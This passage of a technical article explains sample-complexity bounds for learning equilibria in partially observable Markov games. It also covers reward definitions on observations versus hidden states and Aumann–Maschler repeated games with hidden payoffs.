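where $d=S^2A+SO$, and $C$ stands for constants, logarithmic factors and a polynomial in the horizon. The bound is the same for all three kinds of equilibrium. No algorithm can improve on the growth with $\sqrt k$. The sample complexity is therefore $1/\epsilon^2$ times a polynomial in $S$, $A$, $O$, $H$ and $1/\alpha$, up to logarithmic factors.

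A polynomial number of episodes can still be large. A game with the sensor game's emission matrix and two actions per player has $S=2$, $A=O=4$ and $\alpha=0.6$. For $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula without its constants, logarithms and horizon factor gives about 76 million episodes. The formula is an upper bound for the worst game of that size, and an ordinary game may need far fewer.

The proof begins with the optimistic values. As long as the true model is in $\mathcal B$, the optimistic value of any plan is at least its true value. Because $\pi$ is an equilibrium of the optimistic matrix game, nobody can gain by deviating in that game. So for every player $i$

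$$\max_{\mu_i}V_i(\mu_i,\pi_{-i})\;\le\;\max_{\mu_i}\bar V_i(\mu_i,\pi_{-i})\;\le\;\bar V_i(\pi).$$

Suppose a player's equilibrium value in the matrix game is 6, but the player's true value under those policies is 5. A deviation with a true value of more than 6 would also have an optimistic value of more than 6, so the player would have preferred it in the matrix game. The player can therefore gain at most 1 by deviating. In general, the gain is at most $\bar V_i(\pi)-V_i(\pi)$, the amount by which the algorithm overestimated the value of the policies it played. The players have an enormous number of possible deviations, and this argument bounds the gain from all of them without testing any.

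It remains to show that the overrating shrinks. For any plan, two models' values differ by at most $H$ times the difference between their predicted trajectory probabilities, so it is enough to bound the prediction errors. To do this, Liu and colleagues treat the players as one player who receives the joint observation and chooses the joint action, then apply a single-player theorem from *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*. This is valid because the part of the theorem they use holds however the algorithm chooses its plans, provided each record comes from the plan it is stored with.

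The single-player theorem starts from a bound on past errors. Any model that remains after step 5 predicts the plans played so far fairly well, with squared prediction errors that add up to at most a constant times $\beta$. The next plan is different, and the model could be badly wrong about it, but the small number of hidden states limits this. The argument uses a table with a row for every possible record of the first half of a game and a column for every possible record of the second half. With ten steps, four joint observations and four joint actions, the table has about a million rows and a million columns. But the past affects the future only through the hidden state, so each entry is a sum with one term per state, and the table's rank is at most $S$. With two states, every row is a combination of two rows. Altabaa and Yang use this argument, which goes back to work by Littman and Sutton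 in 2001, to bound the complexity of a POMG.

A well-fitting model can therefore predict badly under a new plan only if that plan leads to mixtures of states that the earlier plans rarely produced. Mixtures can differ in only $S$ independent directions, so large errors soon become rare. The proof uses this to show that the sum of the prediction errors grows at most like $\sqrt k$.

The constant $\alpha$ enters because the learner sees observations but never the mixture of states that produces them. The proof describes each step of the game with matrices called observable operators. Each one converts observation probabilities into a mixture of states, moves the mixture forward one step and converts it back into observation probabilities. The first conversion inverts the emission matrix, which can enlarge an error by a factor of $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.01$, an error of 0.001 in the observation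 probabilities could become an error of 0.1 in the mixture.

### Games with fewer observations than states

A game with fewer joint observations than states can't satisfy the condition in a single step, because a matrix with fewer rows than columns always sends some non-zero vector to zero. A sequence of observations may still carry the missing information.

Suppose there are three rooms, and a bell that everyone hears rings only in room A. The players can either stay in the room or move, and moving takes them from C to B, from B to A and from A to C. One observation can't tell B from C, because both are silent. If the players move and listen again, the three starting rooms give three different results:

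| Starting room | Sounds if the players move | Sounds if they stay |
|---|---|---|
| A | bell, silence | bell, bell |
| B | silence, bell | silence, silence |
| C | silence, silence | silence, silence |

The $m$-step emission-action matrix $\mathbb{M}_h$ records this kind of information. It has one column for each state at step $h$, and one row for each combination of $m$ joint observations and the $m-1$ joint actions between them. Each entry is the probability of those observations if the game is in that state at step $h$ and the players take those actions. The multi-step condition requires the matrix's smallest singular value, $\sigma_S(\mathbb{M}_h)$, to be at least $\alpha$. In the bell game with $m=2$, the matrix has eight rows and three columns, and its smallest singular value is 1. One informative sequence of actions is enough, so it doesn't matter that staying fails to separate B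 from C.

The matrix needs at least $S$ rows, so $A^{m-1}O^m$ must be at least $S$. With 1,000 states, four joint actions and two joint observations, this requires $m\ge4$. The smallest $m$ that meets this condition grows logarithmically with the number of states, but a particular game may need a longer sequence to distinguish its states.

Some models satisfy the multi-step condition by design. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) studies a single agent that can choose to measure the hidden part of the state, though measuring may have harmful effects later. The paper proves that every finite model of this kind satisfies the two-step condition with $\alpha=1$ if the reward depends only on the part of the state the agent observes.

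The learner usually doesn't know which actions are informative, so the multi-step version of OMLE-Equilibrium tries random ones. For each new $\pi^k$ it plays $H-m+1$ episodes, and in each the players follow $\pi^k$ up to a different step and then act at random until the end. With four joint actions and $m=4$, the chance of playing a particular sequence of three joint actions is 1 in 64. The sample complexity is now also polynomial in $A^m$, and this exponential growth in $m$ is unavoidable. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* constructs games in which every algorithm needs on the order of $A^{m-1}$ episodes.

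Because of the random actions, the players also no longer play the policies whose regret the theorem bounds. The total shortfall of $\pi^1,\dots,\pi^k$ still grows like $\sqrt k$, but the players may earn much less while learning than these policies would. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) show in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. For a single player and $m\ge2$, they prove that any regret bound polynomial in the size of the problem must grow at least like $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ episodes. Over a million episodes, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt T$ is 1,000, before the other factors. The difference arises because the informative actions may earn nothing. A one-player game is still a POMG, so no general algorithm for POMGs can avoid this loss.

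### What the guarantee leaves expensive

The theorem's regret bound is polynomial in the number of joint actions $A$ and joint observations $O$, but both numbers grow exponentially with the number of players. If each player has three actions and two observations, two players have 9 joint actions and 4 joint observations, while ten players have 59,049 and 1,024. The factor $AO$ in the bound rises from 36 to about 60 million.

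Some games have structure that should make this growth unnecessary. Liu and colleagues show that treating the joint observation as the state turns an extensive-form game, such as poker, into a weakly revealing game with $\alpha=1$. But if two players each have 1,000 possible observations, that game has up to a million states. Algorithms designed for extensive-form games have bounds that scale with the sum of the players' observation counts, which is only 2,000.

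Altabaa and Yang get a similar reduction in games where each agent is affected only by how many others are in each local state and take each action. They replace the hidden state with the smallest set of variables that separates past observations from future ones, and they require future observations to be informative about those variables. With 20 agents, each with two local states and two actions, the rank of the table of pasts and futures is at most 1,764. A model that tracked every agent separately would have $4^{20}$, or about a trillion, combinations of local states and actions. Their condition includes the weakly revealing condition for ordinary POMGs as a special case, and their algorithm learns both equilibria and team policies.

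Computation is a bigger obstacle than data. If two players each have 16,384 deterministic plans, as in the three-step example above, the matrix game has 268 million cells. For each cell, the algorithm must search all the remaining models for each player's highest value. With ten steps, there are $2^{4092}$ cells. Jordan and Kamgarpour describe the method as an extension of the single-player algorithm that replaces a subroutine for finding the best policy with one for finding an equilibrium. The theorem counts only episodes and ignores the computation each call to this subroutine requires.

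Optimism can make the equilibrium step harder too. For the same cell of the table, player 1's highest value may come from one model and player 2's from another. The optimistic values then don't add up to zero, even if the true game is zero-sum, and the matrix game loses the property that makes zero-sum equilibria easy to compute. In a two-player zero-sum game, the learner can compute coarse correlated equilibria throughout instead. These remain easy to compute for a table of a given size, although the table is just as big as before. At the end, each player keeps their own part of the lottery but draws from it independently. If the correlated policy was an $\epsilon$-equilibrium, the independent policies form a Nash equilibrium to within $2\epsilon$.

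The algorithm also needs every player's observations and actions. These are available in a simulator or from a team that shares its logs after training, but an outside opponent may refuse to provide them. OMLE-Adversary, Liu and colleagues' variant for a learner who controls only one player, still needs the other players' observations and actions after every episode.

Finally, the learner must choose $\alpha$ in advance. The true model in the sensor game has $\alpha = 0.6$, so a learner who set it to 0.7 would exclude that model from the start. Setting it to 0.1 would be safe, but the regret bound would be 36 times as large as with 0.6.

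### Sharper bounds and newer results

Later work shows that much of the cost in the original bound came from the analysis. Chen, Bai and Mei (2022), in *Partially Observable RL with B-Stability*, study a single player and replace the weakly revealing condition with a broader one. They require directly that the observable operators don't enlarge errors too much when multiplied together over many steps, which is what the proof needs. Under the multi-step weakly revealing condition, this reduces the number of episodes from about

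$$\frac{S^4A^{6m-4}}{\alpha^4\epsilon^2}\quad\text{to}\quad\frac{S^2A^m}{\alpha^2\epsilon^2},$$

times factors for the horizon and the size of the model class. With nine actions and $m=2$, the factor that depends on the actions falls from 43 million to 81. For the small game that needed 76 million episodes under the original formula, the sharper rate gives about 107,000, again without the constants, logarithms and horizon factor.

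The new analysis covers the single-player version of OMLE and two other algorithms. Liu and colleagues' proof for games uses the single-player bound on prediction errors unchanged, so an improved bound of the same form should improve the result for games too.

The dependence on $\alpha$ and $\epsilon$ can't be improved much, because the 2023 lower bounds for a single player have the same factor $1/(\alpha^2\epsilon^2)$. For $m\ge2$, these bounds also imply that the number of episodes must grow at least like $S^{3/2}$ with the number of states, whereas it grows only like $S$ when the state is visible. The best known algorithms need a number of episodes that grows like $S^2$, so a gap remains.

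Research in 2025 and 2026 has turned to continuing problems, in which the environment never resets. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) reaches regret of order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps for a single player who knows the emission probabilities. An earlier algorithm had reached $T^{2/3}$ against the same benchmark. *From Likelihood Convergence to Parameter Convergence in POMDPs* (Zhang, Amin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a follow-up from the same year keeps the $\sqrt T$ rate when the emission probabilities are unknown, but still requires at least as many observations as states.

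Zhang and colleagues ask when a model that fits the data well must also have nearly correct transition and emission probabilities, apart from the names of the states. OMLE doesn't need this, since it only has to predict observations, but a learner that recovers the probabilities can reuse the model for other rewards and plan from any starting point. The weakly revealing condition alone doesn't guarantee recovery. If every action sent every state to the same 50:50 mixture, the observations would be independent draws from one distribution, and many different emission matrices would fit them equally well.

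Zhang and colleagues therefore also require that different states lead to measurably different next states, that the player tries every action often enough, and that play keeps returning to every state. They bound the error in the probabilities by the gap in log-likelihood between the candidate model and the true one. They also extend the result to models with fewer observations than states, and describe this as the first guarantee of full recovery from finite data for such models.

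All these newer results are for a single player. For general games with several players, Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) and *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still cite Liu and colleagues' 2022 theorem as the known result under the weakly revealing condition.

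## Why do learning theorems define reward on observations rather than states?

OMLE-Equilibrium can find an equilibrium without knowing which hidden state is which, as long as the learner can calculate the players' rewards from the observations. If rewards depend directly on the hidden state, two models can agree on the probability of every observation and still differ on which actions earn high rewards.

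Some papers on POMGs define reward on observations, and others define it on states. In *Posterior Sampling for Competitive RL*, Qiu, Dai and colleagues (2023) study two-player zero-sum games whose reward depends on an observation and both players' actions. In *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, Sang and Maheshwari (2026) use a reward that depends on the hidden state and the joint action.

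| Work | Reward | What the work does |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | $r_i(o_i)$, each player's own observation | Learns from data |
| Qiu and colleagues | $r(o,a,b)$, observation and both actions | Learns from data |
| *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* | $r(o)$, the learner's own observation | Learns from data against an adaptive opponent |
| Liu and Zhang | $r_i(s,\mathbf a)$, state and joint action | Plans in a known game, then learns from data |
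| Sang and Maheshwari | $r_i(s,\mathbf a)$, state and joint action | Approximates a known game by a simpler one |
| Jordan and Kamgarpour | $r_i(s,\mathbf a)$, state and joint action | Learns from data that include each player's rewards |

Defining reward on hidden states is a problem when the learner has to work out the states from data, but not when the game is known, because the game's description specifies which state is which.

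Research on single players is split in the same way. In *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022), the agent receives and sees a reward that depends only on the observation. In *Sublinear Regret for Learning POMDPs* (2021), Xiong, Chen and colleagues use a known reward function of the state and the action, but the agent never sees the rewards it earns. They reason that an agent who doesn't know the state can't know a reward that depends on it. Qiu and colleagues also start from the fact that the players have only an observation of the state, but they conclude that the reward should depend on the observation.

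### Values as averages over trajectories

Suppose each player's reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and depends on that player's own observation. The trajectory $\tau$ then determines the player's total reward, $R_i(\tau)=\sum_h r_{i,h}(o_{i,h})$, and the value of a joint policy $\pi$ under a model $\theta$ is

$$V_i(\pi;\theta)=\sum_\tau \mathbb{P}^{\pi}_{\theta}(\tau)\,R_i(\tau).$$

This formula depends on the model only through the trajectory probabilities. The hidden states help determine those probabilities, but a learner who has the probabilities can ignore the states.

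The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the trajectory distributions of $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are within $\eta$ of each other for every joint policy, then

$$|V_i(\pi;\theta)-V_i(\pi;\theta')|\le H\eta .$$

We can turn one distribution into the other by moving a total probability of $\eta$ between trajectories. The total rewards of two trajectories differ by at most $H$, so the expected total rewards under the two distributions differ by at most $\eta H$. Liu and colleagues use this bound in their proof, but they measure distance by summing the absolute differences in probability, which gives twice the total variation distance.

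The bound $H\eta$ can't be improved in general. Suppose the state is either good or bad, stays the same for all $H=10$ steps, and is visible to everyone. The reward is 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad state. One model starts in the good state with probability 0.50 and another with probability 0.51. Only two trajectories are possible, and the models' probabilities for each differ by 0.01, so $\eta=0.01$. The values are 5.0 and 5.1, which differ by exactly $H\eta=0.1$.

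The same bound carries equilibria from one model to another. If $\pi$ is a Nash equilibrium under $\theta$, then under $\theta'$

$$\max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i};\theta')\le \max_{\pi_i'}V_i(\pi_i',\pi_{-i};\theta)+H\eta\le V_i(\pi;\theta)+H\eta\le V_i(\pi;\theta')+2H\eta .$$

The first and last steps use the value bound, and the middle step holds because nobody gains by deviating under $\theta$. So $\pi$ is a $2H\eta$-equilibrium under $\theta'$. The factor of 2 arises because the learned model's value may be both too low for a deviation and too high for the equilibrium. With $H=10$ and $\eta=0.01$, no player can gain more than 0.2 by deviating, out of a possible total of 10. To guarantee a 0.1-equilibrium, the learner would need $\eta=0.005$.

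The two models have to be close for every joint policy, not just for the equilibrium. Suppose that nobody opens a certain door in equilibrium. A model could correctly predict everything that happens in equilibrium and still be wrong about what is behind the door, and a player might gain a lot by opening it. OMLE-Equilibrium doesn't need a model that is accurate for every policy, because its optimistic values already allow for untried deviations.

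This reasoning works for any reward that the learner can calculate from the trajectory. Liu and colleagues note that their results also hold when rewards are random and depend on the joint observation and joint action. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, the learner's reward depends only on its own observation, so the learner's value is an average over its own observations and actions and can be calculated without the opponent's record.

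### Rewards that depend on an unseen state

The two rescuers' score depends on which door the victim is behind, which is the hidden state. Suppose a learner knows the scoring rules and records the rescuers' readings and actions, but never sees the scores. As the likelihood example showed, sensors that are right 80% of the time and sensors that are right 20% of the time produce the same readings with the same probabilities. When the penalty for splitting up is $-2$ and both rescuers follow their readings, the first model gives a value of 5.36. The second gives

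$$0.04\cdot 10-0.64\cdot 10-0.32\cdot 2=-6.64 .$$

Under the second model, the rescuers should do the opposite of what their sensors indicate. The learner can't tell from the recorded readings and actions which model is right, however many episodes it plays.

Better sensors don't solve this problem. Suppose there are two states, and both players see the same signal, which is always x in one state and always y in the other. Each player then chooses one of two actions. They both earn 1 if their actions match in state 0 or differ in state 1, and otherwise they earn nothing. Two models of this game differ only in the names of the states:

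| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Signal in state 0 | x | y |
| Signal in state 1 | y | x |
| Probability of signal x | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Best play after x | Match | Differ |
| Best play after y | Differ | Match |

The signal reveals the state completely in both models, so $\alpha=1$. The trajectory distributions are identical for every joint policy, so $\eta=0$. However, players who match after x and differ after y always earn 1 in model A and always earn 0 in model B, so the value bound fails by the largest possible margin.

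The same thing happens in longer games if the names in the transition probabilities change too. The probability of a sequence of observations, given the actions, is a sum over all possible sequences of hidden states:

$$\sum_{s_1,\dots,s_H}\mu(s_1)\,\mathbb O(\mathbf o_1\mid s_1)\,\mathbb P(s_2\mid s_1,\mathbf a_1)\,\mathbb O(\mathbf o_2\mid s_2)\cdots\mathbb O(\mathbf o_H\mid s_H),$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of the initial state. Renaming the states consistently only changes the order in which the terms appear. Over ten steps, the same joint policy could be worth 10 in one model and 0 in the other.

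In this game, a learner can find an equilibrium without knowing which model is correct. If both players choose at random with equal probability, neither can change the chance of a match alone, so this is an equilibrium in both models, although it earns only half of what is possible. With only one player, no policy is close to optimal in both models. Suppose the player earns 1 for naming the state correctly. Any policy with value $v$ in model A has value $1-v$ in model B, while the best policy has value 1 in each. Every policy therefore falls short by at least 0.5 in one of the models, and no amount of data about signals helps.

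Xiong and colleagues discuss this problem for their own algorithm, which can estimate the transition and emission probabilities only up to a permutation of the state names. The agent knows the reward for each named state but never sees a reward, so someone has to match the estimated states to the names in the reward function. Xiong and colleagues suggest using outside knowledge, such as which state represents a bullish market and which a bearish one. The rescuers would only need to know that the sensors are right more often than not.

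Outside knowledge of the states' names isn't always enough, because many emission matrices fit the readings equally well if the environment draws a new state at every step. Suppose left and right are equally likely each time, and a single player's sensor is right either 80% or 90% of the time. The player can pay 0.85 for a bet that pays 1 if the state is left. After a "left" reading, the bet loses 0.05 on average with the less accurate sensor and gains 0.05 with the more accurate one. The states are named correctly in both models, but the player can't tell from the readings whether to bet. A second, independent sensor of the same accuracy would distinguish the two cases, because the sensors would agree 68% of the time in the first and 82% in the second.

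### Payoffs as observations

The simplest fix is to let the learner see the payoffs. Liu and colleagues say in a footnote that their convention is equivalent to assuming that the observation contains the reward information. In the matching game, the learner can then distinguish the two models in a single episode, because players who match after signal x receive 1 in model A and 0 in model B. In the betting example, the average payoff after a "left" reading approaches 0.8 or 0.9, before subtracting the cost. After 100 such bets, the average typically differs from its true value by 0.03 or 0.04.

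Payoffs that depend on the state and the actions don't immediately fit the model of Liu and colleagues, in which the observation depends only on the current state. The following construction makes them fit:

1. Replace the next state $s_{h+1}$ with the pair $(s_{h+1},u_h)$, where $u_h$ lists the payoffs the players earned at step $h$.
2. Let the joint observation at step $h+1$ show $u_h$ as well as the usual signals.
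3. Add one step at the end, so that the last payoffs also appear in an observation.

The reward is now a function of the observation because it is part of it. The construction also preserves $\alpha$. A state that contains one payoff never produces an observation with another, so the new emission matrix has a separate copy of the old one for each possible payoff and zeros everywhere else, which leaves its smallest singular value unchanged. However, the model is larger. With two possible payoffs, the numbers of states and observations both double, which multiplies the factor $S^2O$ in the 2022 regret bound by eight.

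The learner's record must include the payoffs, but the players don't have to see them. This matters because players who see their payoffs may use them to choose later actions. One way to record the payoffs without showing them to the players is to add a dummy player who has only one action and receives the payoffs as observations. The joint observation then includes the payoffs, and the real players' histories stay the same.

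In Jordan and Kamgarpour's method, players also use rewards to learn but not to choose actions. The rewards depend on the hidden state and the joint action, and each player sees only their own reward. For each possible window of recent observations and actions, and each next action, a player averages the rewards that followed. The player uses these averages to improve a policy that responds only to past observations and actions. No player needs to know the reward function or identify a hidden state. The averages depend on the other players' policies at the time, so all players have to collect new data after each round of policy changes.

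Players may also learn their rewards only when the episode ends, as in extensive-form games where rewards depend on the state and the joint action. To treat such a game as a POMG, Liu and colleagues set every reward before the last step to zero and make a single payment at the end. They draw this payment from the distribution of the total payoff given the last joint observation and joint action, which may not reveal the hidden states. Values don't change, because in these games the last joint observation contains everything the players have seen and done. For example, in a card game decided by a card that nobody has seen, the final payment would be random even for someone who knew every player's hand.

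The final payoff depends on the probabilities of the hidden states, so a learner who doesn't know the game can't calculate the payoff's distribution in advance. The learner can estimate that distribution only because payoffs become visible at the end of each episode.

*Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) studies a setting where the learner, a single agent, gets more information. It still has to act on observations alone during an episode, but it sees the hidden states afterward. The data then includes the names of the states, so renaming them would change the data. In the betting example, the learner could estimate the sensor's accuracy by counting how often the reading matched the state.

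### Converting state rewards with the emission matrix

If the learner can't see payoffs or states but knows the emission matrix, for example because somebody has tested the sensors, there is another repair. It applies to rewards that depend only on the state. The idea is to find a reward $\tilde r$ on observations that has the right average in every state:

$$\sum_o \mathbb O(o\mid s)\,\tilde r(o)=r(s)\quad\text{for every state } s .$$

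Such a reward exists for every $r$ if the columns of the emission matrix are linearly independent, which the weakly revealing condition guarantees. Take one player's sensor in the sensor game, and suppose the left state pays 1 and the right state pays 0. The two equations are

$$0.8\,\tilde r(\text{left})+0.2\,\tilde r(\text{right})=1,\qquad 0.2\,\tilde r(\text{left})+0.8\,\tilde r(\text{right})=0,$$

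and the solution is $\tilde r(\text{left})=4/3$ and $\tilde r(\text{right})=-1/3$. A "left" reading has to pay more than 1 to make up for the times when the state is left but the reading is wrong.

At every step, the converted reward has the same average as the original, whatever policy the players follow, because their policies affect the state, but given the state, the probability of each observation depends only on the emission matrix. The value of every joint policy therefore stays the same, and the learner can again calculate it from trajectory probabilities.

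The converted reward has a wider range than the state reward, which weakens the value bound. Here its range is $5/3$ instead of 1, so with $H=10$ and $\eta=0.01$ the possible error in the value rises from 0.1 to about 0.17. The range grows as observations become less informative about the state, because the converted reward has to magnify smaller differences in observation probabilities between states. If the sensor were right only 51% of the time, the converted rewards would be 25.5 and $-24.5$, and the possible error would be 5.

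The learner also needs to know the emission matrix, not just estimate it from the readings. If the sensor is right 20% of the time instead of 80%, the same calculation gives $-1/3$ for "left" and $4/3$ for "right". A learner that can't tell these two sensors apart doesn't know which pair of rewards to use, so the conversion turns uncertainty about the names of the states into uncertainty about the reward.

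Even with a known emission matrix, the conversion fails when the reward depends on an action that the player chooses after seeing the same observation. Suppose the two states are equally likely and the player can now bet for free. A bet pays 1 in the left state and 0 in the right state.

| State | Reading | Probability | True payoff of a bet | Converted payoff of a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.4 | 1 | 4/3 |
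| Left | Right | 0.1 | 1 | −1/3 |
| Right | Left | 0.1 | 0 | 4/3 |
| Right | Right | 0.4 | 0 | −1/3 |

A player who always bets earns 0.5 on average under both rewards. A player who bets only after a "left" reading really earns 0.4 on average, but the converted reward gives $0.5\cdot 4/3\approx0.67$. The converted reward is too high after "left" readings and offsets this with negative payoffs after "right" readings, which this player avoids by not betting. If each bet cost 1, betting only after a "left" reading would really lose 0.1 on average but would gain 0.17 under the converted reward.

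Averaging the true reward over the player's belief correctly assigns a reward to what the player has seen. Xiong and colleagues define the expected reward of action $a$ under belief $b$ as $\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$. After a "left" reading, the belief in the left state is 0.8, so a bet is worth 0.8. Half of the readings are "left", which gives the correct value of 0.4. But calculating a belief requires the whole model, including the probabilities the learner is trying to find out. In the example where the environment draws a new state at every step, the two sensors produce the same readings but lead to beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9.

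One can also convert the reward using an observation that the player sees only after choosing the action. Suppose the state stays the same for one more step and the sensor gives a new, independent reading. Let a bet pay $4/3$ if this second reading is "left" and $-1/3$ if it is "right". A player who bets after a first "left" reading then earns an average of 1 in the left state and 0 in the right state, so the value is 0.4 again. This works only if later observations carry enough information about the state in which the player acted, and they carry none if the environment draws a new state at every step.

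### Rewards in models without hidden states

A predictive state representation describes the present by the probabilities of future observations instead of by a hidden state. A "test" is a sequence of future actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. The predictions for a set of core tests are enough to calculate the prediction for any other test, and the set needs no more tests than the equivalent POMDP has states. Because the model refers only to what the agent can observe, it has no state names to confuse.

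A state-based reward may depend on something that no future observation reflects. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations*, determine when a linear function of the predictions can reproduce a state-based reward exactly. They list the probability of each core test's observations from every hidden state, and the reward for each action in every hidden state. The conversion is exact if and only if each action's list of rewards is a weighted sum of the tests' lists of probabilities. The bet that pays according to a second reading meets this condition, because its expected payoff is $4/3$ times the probability of a "left" reading minus $1/3$ times the probability of a "right" one.

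Their main example is an agent that carries loads along a corridor of five cells. It gets a reward of 1 for picking up a load at one end and 1 for dropping it at the other. The agent can see whether it is at the loading end, at the unloading end or somewhere in between, but not whether it is carrying anything. There are ten hidden states, one for each combination of position and load, but only five core tests, because the load never affects what the agent sees. The best linear approximation gives a reward of 0.5 at both ends whether the agent is loaded or not. The agent should therefore go to one end and stay there under the approximation, although under the true reward it should keep moving back and forth.

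Baisero and Amato checked 63 standard test problems and found that 8 fail the condition. They solved 6 of these 8 and ran each policy for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. In the corridor, the policy based on approximate rewards scored 0.6 on the true task, compared with 4.5 for the optimal policy and 1.2 for random actions. It was also worse than the optimal policy in four of the other five problems. In all 8 failing problems, the largest error in the reward was at least half the size of the largest true reward.

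According to Baisero and Amato, earlier work on control with these models handled rewards in two ways. Some papers assumed that a suitable reward function on predictions was already available, which excludes tasks like the corridor. Others made the reward part of the observation. Baisero and Amato object that a reward is a way of ranking behaviour, not a feature of the environment, and that rewards are often available during training but not when the agent is in use.

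Baisero and Amato's solution is to predict rewards alongside observations. The extended model includes predictions such as the probability of a test multiplied by the reward the agent would expect from a particular action afterwards. It can represent the rewards of any finite POMDP and still needs no more predictions than there are hidden states. The agent doesn't see its rewards while acting. On the six problems, the model's policies scored the same as the optimal ones, within simulation error. Baisero and Amato built these models from POMDPs whose rules they already knew, and left finding the right set of predictions from data to future work.

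## Does it change the equilibria if players can see their payoffs?

Adding payoffs to the observations lets a learner estimate rewards that depend on a hidden state, but the players may then use the payoffs too, which in some games changes the equilibrium completely. The classic example comes from Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler, who worked with Richard Stearns on the dynamics of arms control negotiations from 1965 to 1968. Aumann's *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* collects their five papers.

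Renault (2018), in an encyclopedia article also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, describes the game as follows. Chance picks one of two matrices with equal probability and tells only player 1 which one it is:

$$G^a=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad G^b=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In every round, player 1 chooses the top or bottom row of a matrix while player 2 chooses the left or right column. The selected entry is what player 2 pays player 1, so player 1 is the maximiser and player 2 the minimiser. After each round, both players see the moves but not the payoff. The maximiser knows the matrix and can work out the payoff from the moves, but the minimiser can't. This is a POMG whose hidden state, the matrix, never changes.

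### If the payoffs stay hidden

In a single round, the maximiser should play top in matrix $a$ and bottom in matrix $b$. This earns 1 with probability 1/2 whichever column the minimiser chooses. Over many rounds this plan is bad because the first move reveals the matrix to the minimiser, who then plays right in $a$ or left in $b$, and the maximiser earns nothing more.

The maximiser does much better by ignoring the secret and tossing a fair coin to choose the row in every round. The maximiser's moves then carry no information about the matrix, so the minimiser's choice of column can't depend on it. If the minimiser plays left, the maximiser earns 1 only if the matrix is $a$ and the coin gives top, which has probability $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$. If the minimiser plays right, the matrix must be $b$ and the coin must give bottom, which is equally likely. The maximiser therefore expects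 $\tfrac14$ per round whatever the minimiser does, or 25 over 100 rounds. In the last round the minimiser can no longer use what it learns, so the maximiser can use the secret there and raise the expected total to $99/4+1/2=25.25$.

### If the minimiser sees the payoffs

Suppose the minimiser sees the payoff after every round. A payoff of 1 after playing left can only come from matrix $a$, and a payoff of 1 after playing right can only come from matrix $b$. The first payoff of 1 therefore reveals the matrix, even to a minimiser who can't see the maximiser's moves. From then on, the minimiser plays the column that contains only zeros. All other payoffs are 0, so the total never exceeds 1, however long the game lasts.

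The expected total is lower still. The minimiser can play left until a payoff of 1 appears and then switch to right. In matrix $b$ this gives the maximiser nothing, and in matrix $a$ it gives at most 1, so the expected total is at most 1/2. The maximiser can get 1/2 by using the secret in the first round, so the value of the game is 1/2 for any number of rounds. All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so over 100 rounds, showing the minimiser the payoffs lowers the maximiser's equilibrium total from at least 25.25 to 0.5.

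### How much of a secret to use

Aumann and Maschler found a general formula for the long-run value of such games when the moves are public and the payoffs are hidden. Let $p$ be the minimiser's initial probability for matrix $a$. If the maximiser ignores the secret, the players are in effect playing the average matrix $pG^a+(1-p)G^b$, whose one-round value we call $u(p)$. The long-run value per round is $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$, where $\operatorname{cav}u$ is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$.

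In the game above, $u(p)=p(1-p)$. This function is already concave, so the value at $p=1/2$ is 1/4, and tossing a coin is optimal in the long run. In other games, the maximiser gains by revealing all or part of the secret. Renault gives an example of each:

| Matrix $a$ | Matrix $b$ | Ignoring the secret, $u(1/2)$ | Long-run value | Best use of the secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 1/4 | 1/4 | Ignore it |
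| $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$ | −1/4 | 0 | Use it in every round |
| $\begin{pmatrix}4&0&2\\4&0&-2\end{pmatrix}$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0&4&-2\\0&4&2\end{pmatrix}$ | 0 | 1 | Reveal part of it |

In the last game, revealing the matrix completely also earns 0. Instead, the maximiser chooses top with probability 3/4 in matrix $a$ and 1/4 in matrix $b$, and then plays the chosen row in every round. A minimiser who sees top assigns probability 3/4 to matrix $a$. The three columns then give the maximiser 3, 1 and 1 on average, so the maximiser earns at least 1 per round. The same holds for bottom, with the matrices swapped. In general, the maximiser can move the minimiser's belief from $p$ to any set of new beliefs whose average is $p$, and reaches $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$ this way.

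The maximiser can't do better in the long run because beliefs can only move so far. The expected squared changes in the minimiser's probability for matrix $a$ add up to at most $p(1-p)$ over the whole game. In any one round, using the secret gains the maximiser at most an amount proportional to the expected change in belief. From this Renault derives that the average payoff over $T$ rounds exceeds $\operatorname{cav}u(p)$ by at most

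$$\frac{2M\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{\sqrt T}$$

with two matrices, where $M$ is the largest absolute entry. For 100 rounds of the first game the excess is at most 0.1 per round, so the value of the whole game lies between 25.25 and 35.

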